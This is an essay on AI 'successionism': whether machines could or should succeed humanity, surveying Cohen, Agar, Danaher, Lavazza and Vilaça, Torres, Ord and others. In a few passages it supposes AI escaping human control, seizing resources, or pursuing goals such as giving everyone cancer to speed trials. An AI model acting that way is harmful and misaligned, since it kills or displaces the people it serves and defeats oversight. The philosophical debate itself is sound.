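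### Cohen on replacing good things with better ones

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a different attachment in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). Cohen was a socialist, and by conservatism he meant a reluctance to destroy good things, even to make room for better ones. If a museum could get a slightly finer painting by burning a fine one it already had, most of us would want it to keep the one it had. Cohen thought that someone who always makes such exchanges cares about the amount of value in the world and not about the things that have it. He distinguished this reluctance from sentimental attachment, which may make a chipped mug precious only to its owner because her father drank from it. A fine painting deserves keeping for what it is, even by people with no connection to it.

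*Alignment and succession*, an online discussion of the subject, describes a similar example, an engineered forest whose trees grow peaches, walnuts, and handholds for climbers. The forest has glowing mushrooms to walk by at night, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack anyone. The writer finds it delightful but would not want to replace all forests with it.

Cohen's view challenges the arithmetic of the valley, since 45,000 may be more than 6,000 and still not justify the exchange. But Shiller's proposal doesn't destroy any person the way burning destroys a painting. People live out their lives, and what disappears is humanity, which outlasts each of its members as a college outlasts its students. Michael Ghiselin claims that a species is one particular thing, with a beginning and an end. If he is right, a species can be something to keep. Human languages and customs can be too. Keeping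 only a token human community would hardly satisfy Cohen, because most of what he wants to preserve would still be lost.

Cohen thought that this reluctance could be outweighed, so his view doesn't protect humanity absolutely. It also doesn't favor humans over machines. If conscious machines had already lived in the valley for a thousand years, the same reluctance would count equally against replacing them with happier people.

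### Agar on values tied to being human

Agar's defence concerns the lives that humans lead. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences are valuable for members of one species and not for members of another. He was criticising plans to enhance people far beyond human limits, but the point also applies to machines. Chess programs have beaten every grandmaster for years, yet people still watch grandmasters play each other, partly because they can imagine being short of time and afraid of losing. A machine's life might score 9 for reasons that meant nothing to us.

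On Agar's view, Shiller is wrong to put human and machine lives on a single scale. Shiller would reply that some things, such as agony, are bad for anyone, and that a creature free of them is better off by our standards too. That seems right about agony, but it is much less clear about friendship or ambition. If Agar is right, we also can't call the machines' lives worse than ours. His view explains why we might not want to exchange our lives for theirs, but it leaves open whether their lives would be good for them.

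### A robot brought up in Galway

Suppose a couple in Galway bring up a robot that starts out knowing almost nothing. She learns Irish from her grandmother, plays the fiddle badly and falls out with her best friend. She is conscious, and after thirty years most of the town has known her all her life. The various defences of humanity have different implications for her, because they are meant to protect different things.

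| Defence | What it protects | Whether it covers the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | Human beings, as people ordinarily recognise them | Not at first, though her neighbours might come to count her as one of their own |
| Cohen | Valuable things that already exist, including species and customs | Yes, as a valuable being herself and as someone who keeps up local customs |
| Agar | Experiences suited to human bodies and abilities | Partly, if she lives within roughly human limits |
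| Family partiality | Particular people | Yes, for those who love her |

None of these defences is mainly a defence of DNA. Williams comes closest, because he speaks of human beings as a species, but he appeals to how people recognise and side with each other, which they did long before anybody had heard of DNA. The robot's neighbours in Galway know that she is a robot, but they would probably still hide her if Williams's aliens arrived.

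Including the robot is different from accepting machines in place of everyone else. A Brazilian who settles in Galway can become as Irish as her neighbours, but that doesn't mean Ireland would survive if everyone else left. The robot belongs because she shares a town's life with the people in it. A million machines built to enjoy themselves in the same valley would have no people to share that life with. Only Cohen's defence would cover them, and only once they existed.

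### Loyalty to people instead of the species

Some people reject both Shiller's duty to the best-off beings and Williams's loyalty to the species. They think we owe loyalty to people who are alive, such as our parents, friends and neighbours, and that sharing a species with the unborn creates no further obligation. The philosopher Jan Narveson made a similar point in 1973, saying that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, it would be monstrous for machines to starve anyone now living. But it would be no tragedy if people freely stopped having children and machines carried on afterwards, and it wouldn't matter whether future beings had our DNA.

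Anyone who thinks nobody has a claim to a good future before they exist can reject premise 1 of Shiller's argument, since an unbuilt machine would have no claim to be built. Shiller calls the idea that we owe little to future generations extreme. This view also makes it hard to explain what is wrong with ruining the climate for people who would not otherwise have been born.

Even someone who cares only about living people has a reason to care whether humans continue, because so many living people care about that. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so that nobody dies early but humanity ends with the people now alive. He thinks many of them would lose heart, because much of what they do depends on others coming later. Whether machines could replace those others depends on the work. A mathematician might be content for machines to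 finish her proof, but an oncologist's search for a cure for childhood leukaemia would lose its purpose if there were no more children.

This loyalty can also support faster AI development. If AI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill their parents, people who give no weight to the survival of the species will accept a greater risk of human extinction to save them. But the parents might not want that risk taken, especially if they hoped for great-grandchildren.

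### The arguments over successionism

Critics and supporters now call the view that AI is our rightful heir "successionism". Torres (2026), a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word hides a larger group. Successionists would let newly built machines displace us, while many others in Silicon Valley want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres expects biological humans to disappear either way. Torres distinguishes a "replacement view", on which that disappearance is welcome, from a "coexistence view", on which humans and posthumans live side by side, but thinks coexistence is wholly implausible because posthumans would have no use for us and would want the resources we were using up.

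Torres and Shiller disagree about almost everything else, but both expect people and their successors to compete for resources. The competition might be less severe than they think. Machines don't need soil or air, and the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines in space could leave us all of the Earth's sunlight and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky has answered that a billionaire does not give strangers money just because he would hardly miss it. So coexistence depends on whether the machines care about us at all. Even slight concern could lead them to spare us, because they would give up so little, but without it they would not give up even that.

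Torres had earlier compared replacement to eugenics in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025). The paper describes how the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel eventually said it should survive, then said he wanted technology to transform people's hearts, minds and whole bodies. The new proposals rank the human species against something else, rather than ranking groups within it as twentieth-century eugenicists did. The comparison is fair to the extent that eugenicists and advocates of replacement both sort lives into better and worse and want more of the better kind. It is unfair to Shiller in one important respect, because he rejects force, whereas eugenicists had hundreds of thousands of people sterilised against their will.

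*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the view's popularity by the strain of building something that may be catastrophic. People doing this work want a story in which they are heroes and the future turns out well. They can tell themselves that it is better for the good guys to build AI first, that the risk is low, or, less commonly, that the machines deserve to replace us. This explanation is plausible, and it gives AI developers a reason to examine their own motives. But concluding from it that successionism is false would be the genetic fallacy again, because a comforting belief can be true, and people who fear replacement have motives too.

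Many people who expect machines to take over do not welcome it. A worker at a large AI company told the writer Ruxandra Teslo that he did not prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo objects that even such hopeful visions leave little room for people to govern themselves. This objection applies however happy the machines or their subjects are. It differs from the defences of the species because people can lose self-government without anyone dying.

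In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) rejects replacement, though he once believed in it and still finds the case for it compelling. He is right that no law of science requires humans to remain superior to machines, but superiority would not settle who should have the Earth. Adults are superior to toddlers in nearly every ability, and nobody thinks this entitles them to the toddlers' share.

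### What the public thinks

There is little direct evidence about how many people would accept replacement by AI. In *Building an unpopular world* (2026), Teslo reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, who did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. This is only indirect evidence about replacement, because someone might reject an AI utopia simply for fear of losing a job.

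For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber had people compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction was the worst outcome, but most also thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% dead to extinction. They seemed to be thinking mainly of the people who would die. When the researchers told participants that survivors would build a very good future, most said the step to extinction was worse. The researchers did not ask whether a very good future for machines would have had the same effect.

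On the podcast London Futurists, Faggella discussed a coming "political singularity", when people realise that whether to create an AI with godlike powers matters more than any other political issue. Public opinion would matter even to Shiller's argument, because his principle calls for sacrifices only when we would lose comparatively little. If most people would be miserable to learn that theirs was one of the last human generations, premise 4 is false, and his principle does not call for replacing humanity.

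## Machines built to carry on after the last humans

Scheffler, who imagined the infertile world, wanted to know why such news would make people so miserable. He also imagined a more sudden ending, in which you live a long and normal life but know that an asteroid will destroy all human life thirty days after you die. You would not live to see the disaster, but Scheffler still expects that you would grieve and that much of what you do would seem pointless.

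Danaher (2018), in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, reports two lessons that Scheffler drew from this case. One is that events we never experience can add to or reduce the value of our lives. The other is that when we value something, we usually want it to last. For example, a woman who spends forty years restoring a cathedral organ wants someone to play it after she dies.

In the asteroid case, your children and friends would die early, and grief for them might explain your whole reaction. Nobody dies early in the infertile world, but Scheffler expects people to despair there too, so he infers that we also care about strangers who would have come after us. He says we understand a human life as having a place in an "ongoing chain of lives and generations".

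We seem to want later generations to exist, not just to believe that they will. If belief were enough, a pill that made everyone falsely believe in them would solve the problem, but Scheffler doubts that the offer of such a pill would reassure anyone.

The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that this makes life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation draws its meaning from the next and the last one is left with none. Danaher doubts that the troubles of a very distant generation could ruin our lives now. That seems right, since few people lose heart on learning that the Sun will eventually destroy the Earth. People seem to want others to come after them for a long time, even if not forever.

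### Danaher's five steps

Danaher, who teaches in Galway, asks whether those others have to be human. His argument has five steps:

1. The lives that continue after our deaths are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that such lives will continue.
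4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to secure this, in a way that sustains meaning.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

By "artificial offspring" Danaher means robots that perceive the world much as we do and care about similar things, but are harder to kill. They need not be anybody's child in the usual sense, and could start life as adults. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who builds himself a daughter. Danaher wants to create such machines because doing so would give our own lives more meaning, whereas Shiller wanted to make way for machines because their lives would be better than ours. Danaher says that other duties could outweigh his reason.

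He gives several reasons for step 4. Robots would not need air or food and could live long enough to reach other stars. They might have stronger wills and better minds, so they would be more likely to finish our scientific and moral projects. Producing them would not require pregnancy, and designers could spare them hunger and perhaps pain.

Danaher does not ask people to stop having children, and accepts that both kinds of offspring could exist side by side. He could therefore defend his argument with a weaker claim than step 4, because robots could improve the odds that somebody remains even if they were less likely to last than humans. Suppose humans have an 80% chance of lasting another thousand years and robots would have an independent 50% chance. The chance that both disappear is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so the chance that somebody remains rises from 80% to 90%.

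But the two chances may well not be independent. If building the robots made them a danger to us and cut our own chance of survival to 60%, the chance that both disappear would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Somebody would remain in 80% of cases, as before, but the survivors would less often be human. Danaher replies to worries about dangerous machines that we should proceed with care, which is sensible but doesn't settle which of these calculations is closer to the truth.

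### From "human" to "human-like"

Scheffler wrote about human beings coming after us, and Danaher changes this to "human-like beings". He defends the change by pointing out that people in the infertile world grieve for strangers, so what they miss can't be their own genetic children. He suggests that what matters about those strangers is that they would have had similar ways of thinking to ours, similar values and a willingness to build on our knowledge and art. He finds it implausible that what matters is their membership of *Homo sapiens*.

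The infertile world cannot support this step, because all the people missing from it would have been both members of our species and human-like. We cannot tell from our grief at their absence which of the two we would miss. Similarly, if a child gets a rash whenever she eats strawberries and cream together, we cannot tell from that which food causes it.

Danaher has a better test, which repeats the asteroid case with robots. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and a catastrophe will destroy them thirty days after you die. He expects this to upset us about as much as the original. Many readers will feel some of that, but people mind losing the last of anything, and these robots are our only successors.

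A more direct test would ask people to imagine living in the infertile world and learning that robots will follow us. If the species doesn't matter, this news should cheer them up as much as a cure for infertility. Most would probably be somewhat relieved by the robots and overjoyed by the cure. Doubts about whether robots have feelings might explain part of that difference, and a wish for babies another part. Surveys could separate these reasons. But unless they explained the whole difference, human-like successors would provide only some of what people want from later generations.

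Danaher answers several objections to the robots themselves, including that human values grow out of human bodies, which get tired and fall ill. He replies that robots could have bodies too, and that pursuing knowledge, art and the relief of suffering does not depend on falling ill. The relief of suffering is an awkward example, because robots designed not to suffer would have little suffering to relieve among themselves.

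Scheffler thinks that many of our values depend on our being vulnerable, and that we may not even be able to imagine a life without threats. Danaher answers that robots could still have accidents, suffer attacks or run out of power. He also wants their abilities to stay close to the human range, so that they go on caring about our projects. This creates a trade-off, because a robot that can survive ten thousand years in interstellar space would help keep the chain from ending, but it may care about very little that matters to a seventy-year-old woman.

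Someone could also ask why we should not improve humans instead. Danaher replies that a person without our biological weaknesses would amount to an artificial being anyway, and that altering an evolved body is riskier than designing a new one. In the first reply, Danaher overlooks ancestry, which matters to many people. An enhanced woman with human parents would still be descended from us, however much engineers had altered her.

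### Robots as an insurance policy

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose robot successors only as a precaution against human extinction. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), a reply to one of their critics, they assume that the Earth has become uninhabitable for carbon-based life and propose leaving behind successors made of silicon. Engineers would train an AI system to behave in typically human ways and give it as much human knowledge as possible. Lavazza and Vilaça do not propose uploading anyone's mind, which they think would be very difficult.

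Lavazza and Vilaça want the successor machines to have our better traits, with less of our inherited selfishness and aggression and fewer errors of reasoning. They admit that people disagree deeply about which traits to pass on. They propose using machine learning to make the choice more effective and less controversial, and they think the same tools could help people today agree on how to deal with emergencies such as climate change.

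Machine learning probably can't settle the disagreement, because people have to choose a learning program's examples and its measure of success. If half the world's parents mainly want obedient children and the other half want independent ones, a program can report the split or find a compromise, but it can't discover which kind of robot we ought to leave behind. Some early language models gave answers that resembled those of Americans, which shows how easily a choice of training data can favour one group's values.

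Walter Glannon, a critic of Lavazza and Vilaça, objected that machine learning does not guarantee better successors and that nobody has a neutral standpoint from which to define "better". The two agree with him on both points, but reply that people have made real moral progress without such a standpoint and that better tools might speed it up.

Glannon also questioned whether such machines would be an altogether different kind of being from us. Lavazza and Vilaça cite a study by Mei and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire and games that measure trust, fairness, cooperation and attitudes to risk. Its responses closely resembled those of people chosen at random from many countries. This is some evidence that engineers can reproduce human patterns of behaviour. But a model can predict what a trusting person would do without valuing trust, and GPT-4's responses resembled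 those of ordinary people rather than people at their best.

Glannon also worries about what he calls the "freedom to fall". He asks whether machines that could only do right would be better than people, who can do wrong and sometimes choose not to. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that their successors would not be infallible. They would need some freedom to cope with a changing planet, and nobody could predict how they would treat one another. This answer weakens the policy, because the last humans could choose only how the robots began, and the robots' own later choices would decide what became of human values.

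Alexandre Erler raises a more practical objection in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), suggesting that we might do better to spend the effort on preventing extinction. In their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça say that people can do both. They regard extinction as the worst outcome and do not want to hasten it. Doing both is reasonable as long as planning for successors takes few resources, just as householders buy insurance as well as smoke alarms. Erler grants that it might be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case.

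Erler has a stronger objection where AI is the cause of the disaster. A superintelligent machine that had escaped our control might want the computers that the successors run on. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that a network of successors, if it were ready in time, might hold off such a machine. Erler points out that friendly machines powerful enough to protect our successors from it should also be powerful enough to protect us. Without such protection, the successors would survive only if the hostile machine let them.

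Lavazza and Vilaça answer that safety is a problem for every powerful AI, including any that Erler would use to prevent extinction. That is true, but it doesn't resolve his dilemma. Their policy remains worth considering for disasters such as a pandemic or runaway climate change, which would kill people without destroying computers.

Lavazza and Vilaça had also suggested that the hostile machine might be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely. He borrows an example of an AI that is told to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone cancer so it can run more trials. Its makers would have designed it as a tool, so he sees little reason to expect it to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor.

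### Successors that feel nothing

The robots might do everything their makers hoped for yet have no experiences. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves just like a conscious person but feels nothing. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) describes a world of zombies who do experiments, write poetry, sit in bars and support their favourite teams. Would such a world contain anything worth having?

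Hedonists think that pleasure and the absence of pain are all that make a life good, so they say a machine without experiences could not have a good life. Other philosophers believe that knowledge, achievement, friendship and getting what one wants are good in themselves. Erler considers where their view might lead if memories, beliefs and intentions can be defined entirely by what they do, so that having them need not feel like anything. A machine without experiences could then be psychologically continuous with you. On the psychological theory of survival, you could outlive humanity as that machine and go on achieving things, which these philosophers count as good.

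Erler is not persuaded that anyone should want this. He thinks few people would accept extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker. You might become a superb pianist or finish an ambitious novel, but you would never be aware of it, and nobody else would consciously read the book. He also doubts that there would be much value in machines like AlphaZero taking science, morality and culture further and further with no conscious observer.

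The sleepwalker example shows that achievements are worth little *to us* if we never experience anything, but it does not quite show that a world of zombies would be no better than bare rock. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. Someone who agrees could want unconscious robots to stop Venice from sinking after we are gone. But the value would then be in Venice, and the robots would be its caretakers rather than our heirs.

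Danaher thinks consciousness is probably valuable, but he does not think this threatens his argument. He says we cannot observe anyone else's experiences, so we infer them from behaviour, and we should do the same for robots. In his view, the chance that robots lack consciousness should trouble us no more than the chance that our grandchildren will lack it.

This leaves out a second kind of evidence. Your grandchildren have brains that are like yours and grew in the same way, and you know that your own brain produces experience. With a robot, we would have only its behaviour as evidence. That evidence is especially weak if engineers trained the robot to imitate people, as Lavazza and Vilaça propose, because the training would make it talk about its feelings whether or not it had any. A machine that began to describe experiences without having been trained on human talk would be much more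 convincing.

Lavazza and Vilaça accept that an unconscious "zombie" AI would not preserve the value that human beings have. They think such successors could still be useful as witnesses to what people did and as a means of bringing consciousness back, either by building conscious machines or by repeating the natural processes that produced conscious life on Earth. As witnesses, they would be hardly more than an archive, because they would experience nothing. Using them to bring consciousness back could be very valuable, but only in proportion to the chance that it would work.

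They also consider hybrid successors that combine computers with brain organoids, tiny pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. These hybrids might be more likely than computers alone to have experiences, and they would contain human DNA. However, laboratories have kept cells from dead patients growing for decades without anyone regarding the cells as those patients' descendants. Living tissue would also need protection from the conditions that had made the planet uninhabitable for us.

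Erler concludes that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. If people could also survive in them, he says, humanity might disappear without its individual members being lost, which he calls a benign form of extinction.

### A vault of embryos

Frozen embryos might be a surer way to bring consciousness back. In one hypothetical case, the last humans leave 5,000 of them in a vault. A few centuries later, when the air is safe again, automatic equipment thaws the embryos and grows them to term in artificial wombs. Simple robots feed, hold and warm the babies but cannot speak or teach, and no books or recordings survive. Meanwhile, conscious machines on the other side of the world have all human knowledge but no human DNA.

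The children from the vault would not stay speechless for long. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in Managua around 1980, the pupils created a sign language within a few years, although most had arrived without any shared language. Those pupils lived among adults who talked and gestured, so the children from the vault would probably need longer. But they would quarrel, joke, fall in love and raise families, and their descendants might eventually prove Euclid's theorems on their own.

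Johann Frick discusses a similar case, in which each human generation lives without ever knowing that earlier ones existed. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns quotes his verdict that the species survives "but a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Less would be lost in the vault, because only one generation has to start from nothing. Finneron-Burns herself defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

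| What continues humanity | Children from the vault | Machines with all our knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The lineage of births (Hull) | They do, since each has two human parents | They do not |
| Culture (Moravec) | They continue our genes but have lost our culture | They do |
| A similar outlook and similar values (Danaher) | They do in part, and more as they develop arts and sciences | They do, if they care about what we care about |
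| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | They do, once they have a culture and live well | They do not |

The children do better on Danaher's view than one might expect, because they would be born with the needs and attachments from which many human values grow, even though they would know nothing about us. The machines might know our values but not hold them.

The two losses also differ in how easily someone could repair them. If the machines found the children, they could teach them to read, and within twenty years there would be people who knew about Shakespeare and had human ancestors. Teaching could not give the machines human ancestors, but they would have the human genome sequence on file, and with enough skill they might build a living human cell from it. A baby who grew from that cell would break the chain of births, since no parent had passed on her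 DNA by reproduction. Hull's account would therefore make it hard to count her as a member of our species, although most people who held her would readily do so.

### What counts as extinction

Whether humanity has died out in the machines' case depends on what "extinction" means. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, from final extinction, in which the species disappears and leaves no successors. If only the machines are left, humanity has undergone terminal but not final extinction. If the children from the vault grow up, neither has happened, because the species was not gone forever, even though no human was awake on Earth for several centuries.

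Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, so if an AI killed everyone to make paperclips, that would not count as final extinction. This is why Torres adds a third kind, normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have. For people who think nothing has value without consciousness, replacement by zombies would be normative extinction, and as bad as leaving no successors at all.

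Finneron-Burns reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". On this definition, humanity would continue in the machines as well as in the children, and also in the paperclip maker. It would even continue in an intelligent species that evolved from some other mammal after our time and never found our records, which is not what anyone ordinarily means by humanity. Bostrom means the definition to be wide, and he judges separately how well humanity is doing. He does not think all these futures would be good, and he says that a small population living in misery forever would be a catastrophe, although its members would plainly be human.

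Toby Ord defines humanity more narrowly in *The Precipice* (2020). He writes about humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, but adds that if we "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", the word "humanity" should include them. The clever mammals would not count, since we did not give rise to them, and neither would the paperclip maker if it ignored moral reasons. The conscious machines would count if they could act on moral reasons. Zombies are a difficult case because philosophers disagree about whether a being that feels nothing can be a moral agent.

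Ord's rule resembles the one behind Stapledon's numbering of human species, which required both descent from us and a mind of roughly our kind. But "give rise to" is much looser than descent. People give rise to machines by building them, so Ord's wording covers the machines without anyone having to show that manufacture is like birth.

Finneron-Burns rejects both definitions because they would let humanity continue without any humans. She agrees that the survival of the species is not enough for humanity to continue. If a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, she says, humans would continue but humanity would not. She says the same of a world where everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a global tyranny. Like Williams, she appeals to the kinship we feel with our own kind to explain why human bodies matter too.

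Her verdict on the tyranny is hard to accept. Prisoners in a labour camp are as much a part of humanity as anyone, which is a large part of why we want to free them. She observes that philosophers often build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it, and her own definition does this too. It would be clearer to say that humanity survives in the labour camps and is suffering terribly. It would also be clearer to say that the machines are not *Homo sapiens*, and then ask how good their existence would be.

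Torres warns that the wide definitions can mislead the public. Two people may both call for preventing human extinction when one wants to save the species and the other would be content for machines to replace it. The warning is fair, and anyone who campaigns against extinction should say which kind they mean. But using a wide definition doesn't make someone indifferent to people. Ord can count moral machines as part of humanity and still regard the killing of eight billion people as an atrocity.

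### Whether the policy is worth buying

People who agree on a definition can still disagree about why extinction would be bad. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some people object only to the process, because it would cause suffering and cut lives short. Others also object to the state. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live if humanity lasted another ten million years. Those who object only to the process reply that nobody is harmed by never existing.

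Billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and too young. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, by Mogensen, notes that the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them, and lists several answers to why that matters. One is that there could be many more good lives, in which case machines would serve as well as people, but only if they were conscious. Another is that humanity is itself a valuable thing that we should conserve, in which case machines could keep our music and our buildings but not our species. Toby Handfield thinks that the strongest reasons to prolong the species will come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. If so, much depends on what those people want continued, and by whom.

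Lavazza and Vilaça's insurance could matter even to someone who objects only to the process of dying out, although it takes effect after everyone is dead. The last people might live for decades knowing that nobody would follow them, and their despair would be part of that process. One of them might be less unhappy if she could teach her grandmother's songs to a machine that loved them. But if the machine only seemed to love them, it would comfort her in the same way as the pill that nobody wanted to take.
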